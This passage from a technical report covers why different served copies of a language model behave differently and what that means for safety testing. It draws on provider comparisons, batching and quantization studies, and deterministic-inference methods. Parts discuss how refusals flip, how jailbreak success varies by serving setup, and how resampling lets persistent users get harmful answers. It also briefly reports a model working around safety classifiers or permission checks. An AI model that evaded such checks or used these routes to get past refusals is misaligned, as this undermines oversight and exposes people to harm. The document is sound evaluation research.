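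None of this was silent divergence, because the model was responding to different settings, history or instructions. Users couldn't easily distinguish the two, since they were typing the same words as before. An operator can check by replaying the complete request on a healthy copy of the model. If the answer is still poor, the request is the likely cause.

Testing missed these changes too. The reasoning bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

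OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its own coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team attributed the complaints to several smaller problems and to gradual shifts in behaviour that new features had partly encouraged, rather than to a single large fault.

### The same weights from different companies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model with its own software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3/R1 in a sample from late 2025. Their listed prices varied less than their speed, context length and error handling. The study didn't compare the quality of their answers.

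Services such as OpenRouter forward each request to one of many providers, so their users in effect use a mixed fleet. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) explains that OpenRouter introduced an option that uses only providers with measurably better success at calling tools.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, compared vendors of its K2 model on 4,000 requests. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether a vendor's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service, and whether it formats the calls correctly. Agreement is an F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made. Because sampling is random, the official service agrees with itself only about 84% of the time, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The table shows some of the November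 2025 results for one version of K2.

| Service | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement with official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Together's copy called tools on the right requests but often formatted the calls incorrectly. Groq's copy formatted all its calls correctly but made them on different requests. The vendor Chutes' copy of a reasoning version of K2 made 3,657 tool calls, while Moonshot's service made 1,958.

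By November 2026, most providers matched a trusted copy of the same model on tests of ability, but a sizeable minority didn't. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran its own copies of six open models and compared 103 commercial services with them on tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. A score of 100 means a service matches the company's copy.

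| Model | Services | Significantly below 100 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 |

Chance alone should put only two or three accurate services below the line, so most of the 24 shortfalls are real. But the margin of error averages about 4 points, so some of the other 79 services may have smaller losses.

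Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, September 2026) lists OpenRouter's scores for an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on science questions and 81% on a tool-calling test, while DigitalOcean's scored 75% and 58%. These tests differ from those of Artificial Analysis, so the two sets of results don't show whether providers fixed anything in between.

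### What goes wrong between the weights and the answer

Formal statistical tests can show that two providers' outputs differ, but finding the cause usually takes detective work. One engineer recorded such an investigation in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. On Moonshot's test, K2 running on vLLM made only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. Two of the faults were in the chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the single text that a model reads:

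- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and didn't answer as an assistant.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the template pasted the code for that structure into the prompt.

A third fault made the software discard correct output. The model sometimes labelled a call "search:2", but the software required a longer name beginning with "functions" and threw the whole call away. After the engineer and Moonshot's team fixed the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000. About a quarter of calls still failed, often because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose, but vLLM didn't yet have this feature for K2. Four vendors in Moonshot's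 comparison may have lacked it too, since 72 to 73% of their calls were in the right format, close to the rates for unmodified vLLM and SGLang, a similar program.

Tool-call errors can occur without affecting the rest of a model's performance. Two services for Muse Spark Open turned text such as booking numbers into numerical values. This cut their tool-calling scores from 59% to about 50%, but their other scores stayed within 2 points of the trusted copy's. In the first edition of the index, in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some gpt-oss-120b services scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for its own copy.

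Hidden settings can do as much damage. *The Silent Hyperparameter* compared five serving programs with a standard reference program, using the same weights, one request at a time and greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of school mathematics problems on the reference program but 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt and penalized repeated words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty by 11.7. Other causes remained after the settings matched. For example, LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, and changing this rule alone shifted the same model's score on a science test by 3.5 points.

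A service may also ignore a setting the user has chosen. Willison reports that Microsoft traced a low gpt-oss-120b score to an old version of vLLM that ran every request at medium reasoning effort, whatever the user had asked for. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) attributes many odd benchmark results to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's official service now enforces the right ones in reasoning mode.

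The lowest scores in Artificial Analysis' comparison mostly came from limits on output length. One GLM-5.3 service cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, often before the model had finished reasoning. It scored 7.6% on the academic questions, compared with 63.6% for the trusted copy. Other services lost long answers to time limits or broken connections. These are outright errors, but a user who sees only a wrong or missing answer may blame the model.

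Quantization, often the first cause people suspect, did little harm in this comparison. All three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights matched the trusted 8-bit copy, and a 4-bit service for Muse Spark Open matched a 16-bit one. These matches are weak evidence that refusals were unaffected, since Kadadekar found quantized models that kept their quality but refused far fewer harmful requests.

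### Refusals under serving errors

None of these provider comparisons tested whether the services refuse harmful requests. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December 2026, but its comparison of services covers only ability. Anthropic's account of the 2025 faults doesn't mention refusals either. The company's routine safety evaluations missed the faults, but this is weak reassurance because its quality benchmarks missed them too.

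A serving error like the top-k bug could affect refusals. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the first token of a refusal has a probability of 95%, a compliant opening has 4%, and all other tokens together have 1%. If the sampler drops the most likely token, the compliant opening's probability rises to 80%. A real model might have several ways to begin a refusal, and would then probably still refuse.

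In the most direct measurement, *The Silent Hyperparameter* found that the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the serving program, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted nearly all of them on every program. On vLLM, 52% of the prompts succeeded against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama. The DeepSeek model may have been more sensitive because many of its refusals were borderline. The researchers traced causes only for the mathematics and science tests, so the 8.9-point difference could come from hidden settings, rounding or both.

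## What a safety test of one copy shows about the others

To measure how often a deployed model gives harmful answers, a developer usually tests it on a limited set of servers. This gives an estimate of the tested copies' failure rate, based on a finite number of prompts. To apply that estimate to the whole fleet, the developer must assume that the other copies fail at the same rate. Running more tests on the same servers improves the estimate but doesn't support the assumption.

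### Averages over unequal groups

Suppose a fleet has several groups of servers. Group i handles a share w_i of the requests and fails on a fraction r_i of them. The fleet's failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by traffic:

fleet rate = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …

Anthropic's 2025 routing fault at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests. Suppose that a group of this size fails 1% of the time, while all the other servers fail 0.01% of the time:

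0.992 × 0.01% + 0.008 × 1% = 0.0179%

The small group of servers causes 45% of the failures and nearly doubles the overall failure rate. A test on the other servers would miss those failures.

Safety reports do include rates as low as 0.01%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

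Test requests sent through the production router would reach the faulty group only in proportion to its traffic, which is about 80 of every 10,000 requests. Over 10,000 requests, the expected number of failures would rise from 1 to 1.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the faulty group, the developer needs to send it about 300 requests, which takes about 37,500 requests in total if the router chooses the servers. The healthy servers would also produce three or four failures in that many requests, so the developer has to record which server gave each answer.

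The weights should reflect the kind of request the test is about. If long jailbreak prompts go mainly to servers set up for long inputs, those servers' share of harmful requests could be much larger than their share of traffic.

### What a test without failures rules out

If a copy fails a fraction p of independent tests, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3%, and lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 such tests.

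The limit applies only to the conditions that the tests sampled. Suppose all 30,000 tests ran on the servers that handle 99.2% of the traffic. The fleet's failure rate could still be as high as 0.81% if the untested servers failed every time. That case is extreme, but more tests on the same servers cannot bring the fleet's limit below 0.8%. The developer needs either tests on the remaining servers or good evidence that they behave like the tested ones.

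Repeating prompts can make the sample size look larger than it is. Running 100 prompts ten times each under greedy decoding on an idle server gives little more information than running them once, because most of the answers will be the same.

A safety test's results also depend on the choice of prompts. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmark from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the benchmark's error rates don't represent average traffic. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI updated the section on alignment tests to warn that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

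### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar's batching paper provides the most direct evidence on whether a model that refuses a request under one serving condition also refuses it under another. It combines four studies of open models under greedy decoding.

One study compared how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32. It covered harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias, with tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness as controls. An automated scorer gave the batched answer a different label from the one given alone on 0.51% of the safety items and 0.14% of the control items. A smaller repeat on selected prompts found higher rates, 1.68% and 0.42%, but a similar ratio.

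Kadadekar then read 63 of the flagged cases and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. The other 46 were scoring mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. This lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, or about one item in 600. Scoring mistakes may also explain part of the gap between safety and capability items, since multiple-choice answers are easier to score than refusals. The review covered only flagged cases, so it couldn't find changes the scorer had missed.

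The gap disappeared when Kadadekar extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Changes from compliance to refusal (159) outnumbered changes in the other direction (81). Flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across the models. The type of safety training had no detectable effect on the rate, though 15 models are too few to rule one out.

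Output instability, the share of answers whose text changed at all under batching, predicted the flip rate much better (r = 0.909, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some of this correlation is automatic, because this scorer matches fixed patterns, so a label can't change unless the text does, and it can mislabel reworded refusals. But output instability is still a useful screen because a developer can measure it without judging whether any answer is harmful.

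In another study, Kadadekar varied the content of the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect. The study could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the three-model study. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe answers, 28 were from safe to unsafe. That would be very unlikely by chance if the changes were independent, but several may have come from the same prompts. In the 15-model study, more changes went from unsafe to safe, so the direction probably depends on the models and prompts.

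Kadadekar also reran 55 items whose labels had changed in the three-model study. With vLLM's standard routines, 22 of the labels changed again, all on safety items. With batch-invariant routines, none of the labels or texts changed. This is strong evidence that the order of the arithmetic caused these label changes. It doesn't show how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose only items whose labels had changed before.

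The 0.16% figure is based on one reviewer's judgement of 17 flips. With so few flips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.09% to 0.26%, even if the reviewer judged every one correctly. The studies also don't cover very large models split across many chips, or answers generated by random sampling.

### How much random sampling changes a refusal

Most services sample their responses, so a request near the boundary of what the model refuses may get a refusal one time and an answer the next, even on a single copy. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, using five random seeds at each temperature. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests that got more than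 one label across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the changes in that row must come from numerical noise or from the judge. Larsen separated the two by looking at requests where all five answers were identical. Llama gave identical answers to 643 requests (73%), and the judge was inconsistent on one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers to 154 (18%), and the judge was inconsistent on nine. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it caused about 50 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0, but only one or two of Llama's 45.

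Larsen also used a different judge to measure how often the label of a single Llama answer differed from the majority label of five. It differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1, so disagreement was about seven times as common with sampling as with only the noise that remained under greedy decoding.

Even Larsen's lowest figures are far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two measure different things. Larsen counted a request as unstable if any of its five answers got a different label from the others, even if the only change was from refusal to partial help. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests got more than one label, or 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Larsen's models were also larger, and many of the requests were borderline. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers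 got the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A high rate of unstable requests on such a test can therefore reflect uncertainty about copyright more than a danger of serious harm.

The choice of judge can matter more than either source of randomness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when another model judged the answers. The same judge can also label identical answers differently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two sets of judgements of identical answers and found that between 1% and 8% of the labels differed, even though each label was a majority vote. A developer who finds a difference of 1% between two groups of servers should therefore grade identical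 answers twice before attributing the difference to the servers.

Testing each prompt once also understates what a persistent user can get. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the share of jailbreaks that succeeded at least once rose with the number of answers sampled. Much of the increase came between a few samples and a moderate number.

### Whether the noise matters in a large fleet

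Numerical noise is probably negligible on a service that samples its answers. Whether the model refuses a borderline request already depends on a random draw, and rounding changes the odds only slightly. An attacker who is refused can also ask again. Larsen calculated that, across the 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once, the typical attacker would need only two attempts. Noise matters more under greedy decoding, where a refused request would otherwise get the same refusal every time.

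Scale is one reply to this argument. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. If request i produces a harmful answer with probability p_i, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This can be close to 1 even when every p_i is tiny. But the formula applies to a fleet of identical copies too. Numerical noise makes things worse only if it produces more harmful answers than it prevents.

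Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and batching changes the decision on 0.16% of them, or 160. If the changes split as they did in the 15-model study, about 54 requests that would have been refused if processed alone would get a harmful answer, and 106 that would have got a harmful answer would be refused. If they split as they did in the study of mixed batches, about 145 would change to a harmful answer and 15 to a refusal. The evidence is therefore inconsistent on whether batching increases or reduces harmful answers overall, which matters at this scale.

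Jones and colleagues also propose a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test prompt, often directly from the model's token probabilities, and extrapolate from the ten highest. The method assumes that −log p for the worst prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more such steps bring it to 3.4, so the worst prompt in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten.

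This forecast helps extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, but it doesn't account for differences between copies because it uses probabilities from the tested copies. If another group of servers is more likely to comply with the same prompts, the forecast will be too low for that group.

Lasting differences between groups are the stronger reply, because testing more requests doesn't average them out. In Kadadekar's quantization study, refusal rates fell by at least 12 percentage points in the copies that refused less but kept their quality. If 1% of a fleet's traffic went to a copy with a 12-point drop, the fleet's overall rate of compliance with harmful requests would rise by 0.12 percentage points. That is close to the whole batching effect in the three-model study, but here all of the change is in the unsafe direction and comes from a single group of servers.

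Batch-invariant routines wouldn't remove all lasting differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that they make results repeatable on one type of chip but that results can still differ between types. Kadadekar recommends checking quantized copies first and then the batch settings actually in use, with capability questions as a control. That order makes sense given the sizes of the measured effects.

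### What developers disclose about the tested configuration

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, identify the tested model mostly by its version, safeguards and settings. Anthropic sells one set of weights as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards on Fable, and its system card states which of the two each evaluation used. The tests used the final weights unless otherwise noted. The card also reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

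OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's responses to harmful requests without the deployed product's extra safeguards. The full product should therefore be safer than the results indicate, but the test doesn't show whether the model itself behaves the same on every server. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports how results change with reasoning effort. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it rewrite the final reply in recent anonymized conversations with an earlier model. This makes the prompts more realistic, but a test before release can't cover servers added later.

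Under *Scope of testing* in the system card for its older o1 model, OpenAI warned that the production model's exact scores might differ slightly from those in testing, depending on system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors.

The tested copy can also be the faulty one. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after publishing the card because the original evaluations were misconfigured.

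Outside testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when safeguards in Claude Code flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. The answer didn't mention the switch, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' results. Otherwise they would have measured a weighted average of both.

### What the EU code of practice requires

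The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of models that could pose very large-scale risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is a voluntary way to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. The rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

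Several of the code's provisions support testing a model as it will run. According to the introduction, risk assessment should consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as developers can reasonably foresee them. The quoted phrase probably refers mainly to how much computation a model can use, but the code gives a broader reason for considering such factors, which is that they can change how well safeguards work. Developers must also describe the versions of the model in use and how their risks differ.

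Under the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tests must match the expected context of use, such as the model's tools and the software around it, and must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use and by rerunning tests under different conditions. If new developments seriously undermine that evidence, the developer has to update its report to the EU's AI Office.

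None of these provisions mentions batch size, chip type or number format. The glossary defines versions of a model by examples, such as different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and says the versions to assess include those that are "used widely". A quantized copy serving many users could reasonably qualify, but it is less clear that a small group of misconfigured servers would.

The code also has lighter requirements for a version that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Among other conditions, its capability scores must not be meaningfully higher, and the developer must not know of differences that would foreseeably raise the risk. A quantized copy would usually meet the condition on scores, but the one on known differences is harder to meet, given the evidence that quantization can weaken refusals.

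Under the security rules, developers are to keep a registry of every device and location that stores a model's unreleased weights. The registry is meant to protect the weights from theft, but a safety team could also use it to find servers that its tests missed.

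## Making copies compute identical results

Since a developer can't test every replica, they can instead try to make all replicas compute identical results. The most thorough way is to rewrite the server's numerical routines, called kernels, so that batch size never changes the order in which they add numbers. This removes the differences caused by load but slows the server down. Several faster methods remove only some of the differences or apply to only some requests.

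### Fixing the order of addition

Most of a model's operations handle each number separately, so other requests in the batch can't affect the results. Thinking Machines identifies three operations that add numbers up: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers representing each token, using the average of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel assigns each list to one core of the chip, which adds all the squares in a fixed order. In a small batch, this leaves some cores idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split each sum among several cores.

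In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the table of results into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core. With a small batch, an ordinary kernel may split the sums or switch to a different built-in multiplication instruction, and either change can alter the order in which numbers are added. The simplest fix is to use one configuration for every batch size. In Thinking Machines' tests, this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the gap was larger for very small batches.

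Attention is harder because the kernel has to combine information from all the earlier tokens. When a model writes one token at a time, there is too little work to keep the chip busy unless the kernel splits this sum. Always using the same number of splits doesn't make the result batch-invariant. Suppose the kernel always uses four:

- If the server processes a 1,000-token text all at once, each split covers 250 tokens. The sum for token 600 then has three groups: tokens 1–250, 251–500 and 501–600.
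- If the server reaches token 600 while generating the text, there are only 600 tokens so far, and each split covers 150. The same sum now has four groups.

The solution is to fix the size of each split. With splits of 256 tokens, the groups for token 600 are 1–256, 257–512 and 513–600 in both cases. A 1,000-token text has three splits of 256 and one of 232. Longer texts have more splits, but the boundaries stay in the same places. The software also has to write new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so that it processes old and new tokens as one sequence.

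### What exact agreement costs

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and another with a better attention kernel took 42.

vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives early figures for SGLang. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) report later measurements.

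| Test | Program | Cost compared with the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | Mostly 25–45% slower |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026, 8B model | SGLang | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026, 8B model on one GPU | SGLang | 39–49% longer per answer |
| Xin and colleagues, 30B and 70B models on four GPUs | SGLang | 1.6–6.3 times as long per token |
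| Xin and colleagues, 30B and 70B models on four GPUs | vLLM | 2.8–10.3 times as long per token |

The highest figures come from heavy loads, where the slower mode can't keep up and requests wait in a growing queue.

Xin and colleagues argue that much of this slowdown is avoidable. The built-in modes use one conservative kernel for each operation, whatever the batch. Many faster kernels are also batch-invariant on their own, but the serving program chooses between them by batch size, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent keeps the fast kernels, tunes the few values that determine the choice to suit the expected traffic, and then fixes those values. On the two larger models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary mode. It can run more slowly if the traffic changes. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took 4.2 times as long on long documents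 as settings tuned for those documents.

Some developers now build batch invariance into a model's software from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. For attention, it uses one kernel that keeps each sum on a single core and another that spreads the sum over several cores but adds in the same order. The report describes this method's overhead as negligible but gives no figure.

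Hardware support has also widened. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed only NVIDIA's newer H and B series as supported. The current edition lists NVIDIA chips from the A100 generation onward, AMD's Instinct chips and some Intel chips. The feature is still in beta.

An operator can also keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch. Many kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same, whatever the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) calls these kernels position-invariant and pads every batch to the same shape. In tests with batches of four, *BlockLock* found that fixing the shape slowed vLLM by 5.4 to 6.9%, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time taken.

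### Checking tokens and repairing them

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary way and then corrects any that depend on the batch:

1. The server processes the prompt with a fixed order of addition, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in ordinary batches.
3. It runs these tokens through the model again in a single pass of fixed size, which shows what the model would choose at each position under a fixed order of addition.
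4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next one from the check and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, then continues from there.

The user sees only checked tokens. Checking many known tokens together takes much less time per token than generating them one by one. Larger windows of tokens make the check more efficient but waste more work when the check disagrees with a generated token. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with windows of 32, and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests at once.

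An operator can turn on LLM-42's check for selected requests, such as safety tests. In one experiment, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer. The server produced 911 tokens per second with LLM-42, 931 in the ordinary mode, and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows the whole batch. LLM-42 is less attractive when every request needs the check. Xin and colleagues tested that case on a newer version of SGLang, and answers took four to five times as long with LLM-42 as with Detent.

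Most flips happen at small margins, so Chu and colleagues check a token only when its margin is below a threshold. They raised the threshold for each model until every text in a calibration set matched the reference. The table shows the slowdown with batches of eight.

| Model | Steps checked | Slowdown, checking small margins | Slowdown, checking every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
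| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

For the DeepSeek model, selective checking was slower than checking everything. Its advantage also shrinks in larger batches. With 64 requests, selective checking slowed Llama by 74%, compared with 107% for checking every token. The prototype had to restart generation after each repair, so a version built into the serving program should be faster. But the method offers no guarantee for new prompts, because it would miss a flip above the threshold. Chu and colleagues tested it only with greedy decoding.

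### Using more digits

LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, reduces rounding error by computing in FP32. It stores weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than running entirely in FP32. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers differed between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16. The configurations included two types of NVIDIA chip, so LayerCast also reduces differences between chips, which batch-invariant kernels don't address. However, Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast made five models 133 to 374% slower.

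Du and colleagues compute only the logits in FP32, and only when the margin is below 0.001. This happens at about 1% of steps and adds less than 4% to the running time. For TinyLlama, the share of mathematics prompts on which BF16 and FP16 copies produced identical text rose from 41% to 63%. The share rose by 36 percentage points for one Llama model and did not change for some Qwen models.

Using FP32 more widely can make agreement worse. Recomputing the last step for every token gave 60% agreement, but extending FP32 to earlier layers gave 44%. Du and colleagues explain that recomputing steps where the copies already agree can create new disagreements. Their method also didn't improve agreement for batches of eight, and it raised agreement by only one percentage point when every layer ran in FP8. In both cases, most of the error comes from earlier layers, and recomputing the last step can't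 remove it.

### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty change the model so that fewer steps are at risk. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty for small margins:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − margin)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which disappears once the margin reaches m. The value of m is twice the size of a disturbance that only one step in 1,000 exceeds, because the top logit can fall while the second rises.

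Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics data, this method reduced flips by 35% and lowered the share of answers that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%. It also lowered accuracy, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at about the same margins as before, so a system that checks small margins would still need a similar threshold. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, and the largest model trained had only half a billion parameters.

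The penalty favours whichever token is already ahead, right or wrong, so it could stabilise a harmful answer as easily as a refusal. The study didn't test this.

### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

Exact agreement also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, receives a reward for each and learns to favour the better ones. A serving program usually generates the answers, and a separate training program recomputes their probabilities. The standard method assumes that both programs run the same model. If they round numbers differently, the model is trained on answers that came from a slightly different model.

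Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the first run, which didn't correct for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, the reward collapsed partway through. The second run corrected for it by weighting each sample by its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. For example, if the trainer gives a token 40% and the sampler gave it 50%, the weight is 0.8. This run stayed stable, as did the third, in which the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit. Exact agreement was therefore sufficient to prevent the collapse, but not necessary.

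Xin and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a training recipe already known to collapse in BF16. With ordinary software, the reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and the model's score on competition problems dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With exact agreement, the reward reached 0.84, but training took 18% longer per token. Both teams compared single runs, so it is unclear how often the mismatch causes a collapse.

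### What exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee

Batch-invariant kernels don't make results identical across different chips or software versions. Xin and colleagues promise matching results only for one combination of model, software, hardware and settings. Changing the number of chips per replica or retuning Detent can change the text.

The guarantee can also fail within a single set-up:

- *A faulty assumption about the software.* *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeating a BF16 computation on one type of NVIDIA chip gave identical results at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic setting didn't help. The cause was an attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and turning it off restored exact repeats.
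- *Mixed sampling settings.* SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists random sampling as compatible with its deterministic mode. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling.
- *Shared scales.* Some FP8 systems set the scale for rounding activations from the largest number in the whole batch. Another user's request can then change the rounding itself, even if the order of addition is fixed.

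A faulty chip can still return wrong numbers, and a misconfigured router can send requests to the wrong server. Exact arithmetic does make such faults easier to find, because healthy replicas with the same set-up should never disagree. DeepSeek's engineers give easier debugging as one reason for making training deterministic.

Making answers repeatable doesn't make them correct. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three loads. The model's answers to 33 problems changed with the load in ordinary SGLang, but none changed in SGLang's deterministic mode. Accuracy was between 93.5% and 94.2% in both modes at every load. Likewise, batch-invariant kernels stopped the label changes in Kadadekar's refusal tests, but they can't correct a model that consistently complies with a harmful request.

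### Whether variation is worth keeping

Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic inference the default. In their view, a model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single repeatable answer hides most of it. They report that tests that use one greedily decoded answer per prompt miss abilities that appear under sampling and underestimate how often a model fails when someone rewords the prompt. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also lose accuracy when every attempt is the same.

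Their safety argument is that greedy testing can miss rare harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. A greedy test will probably show only the refusal, however often the evaluator repeats it, while 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. They add that with determinism, an attack prompt that works once will work every time.

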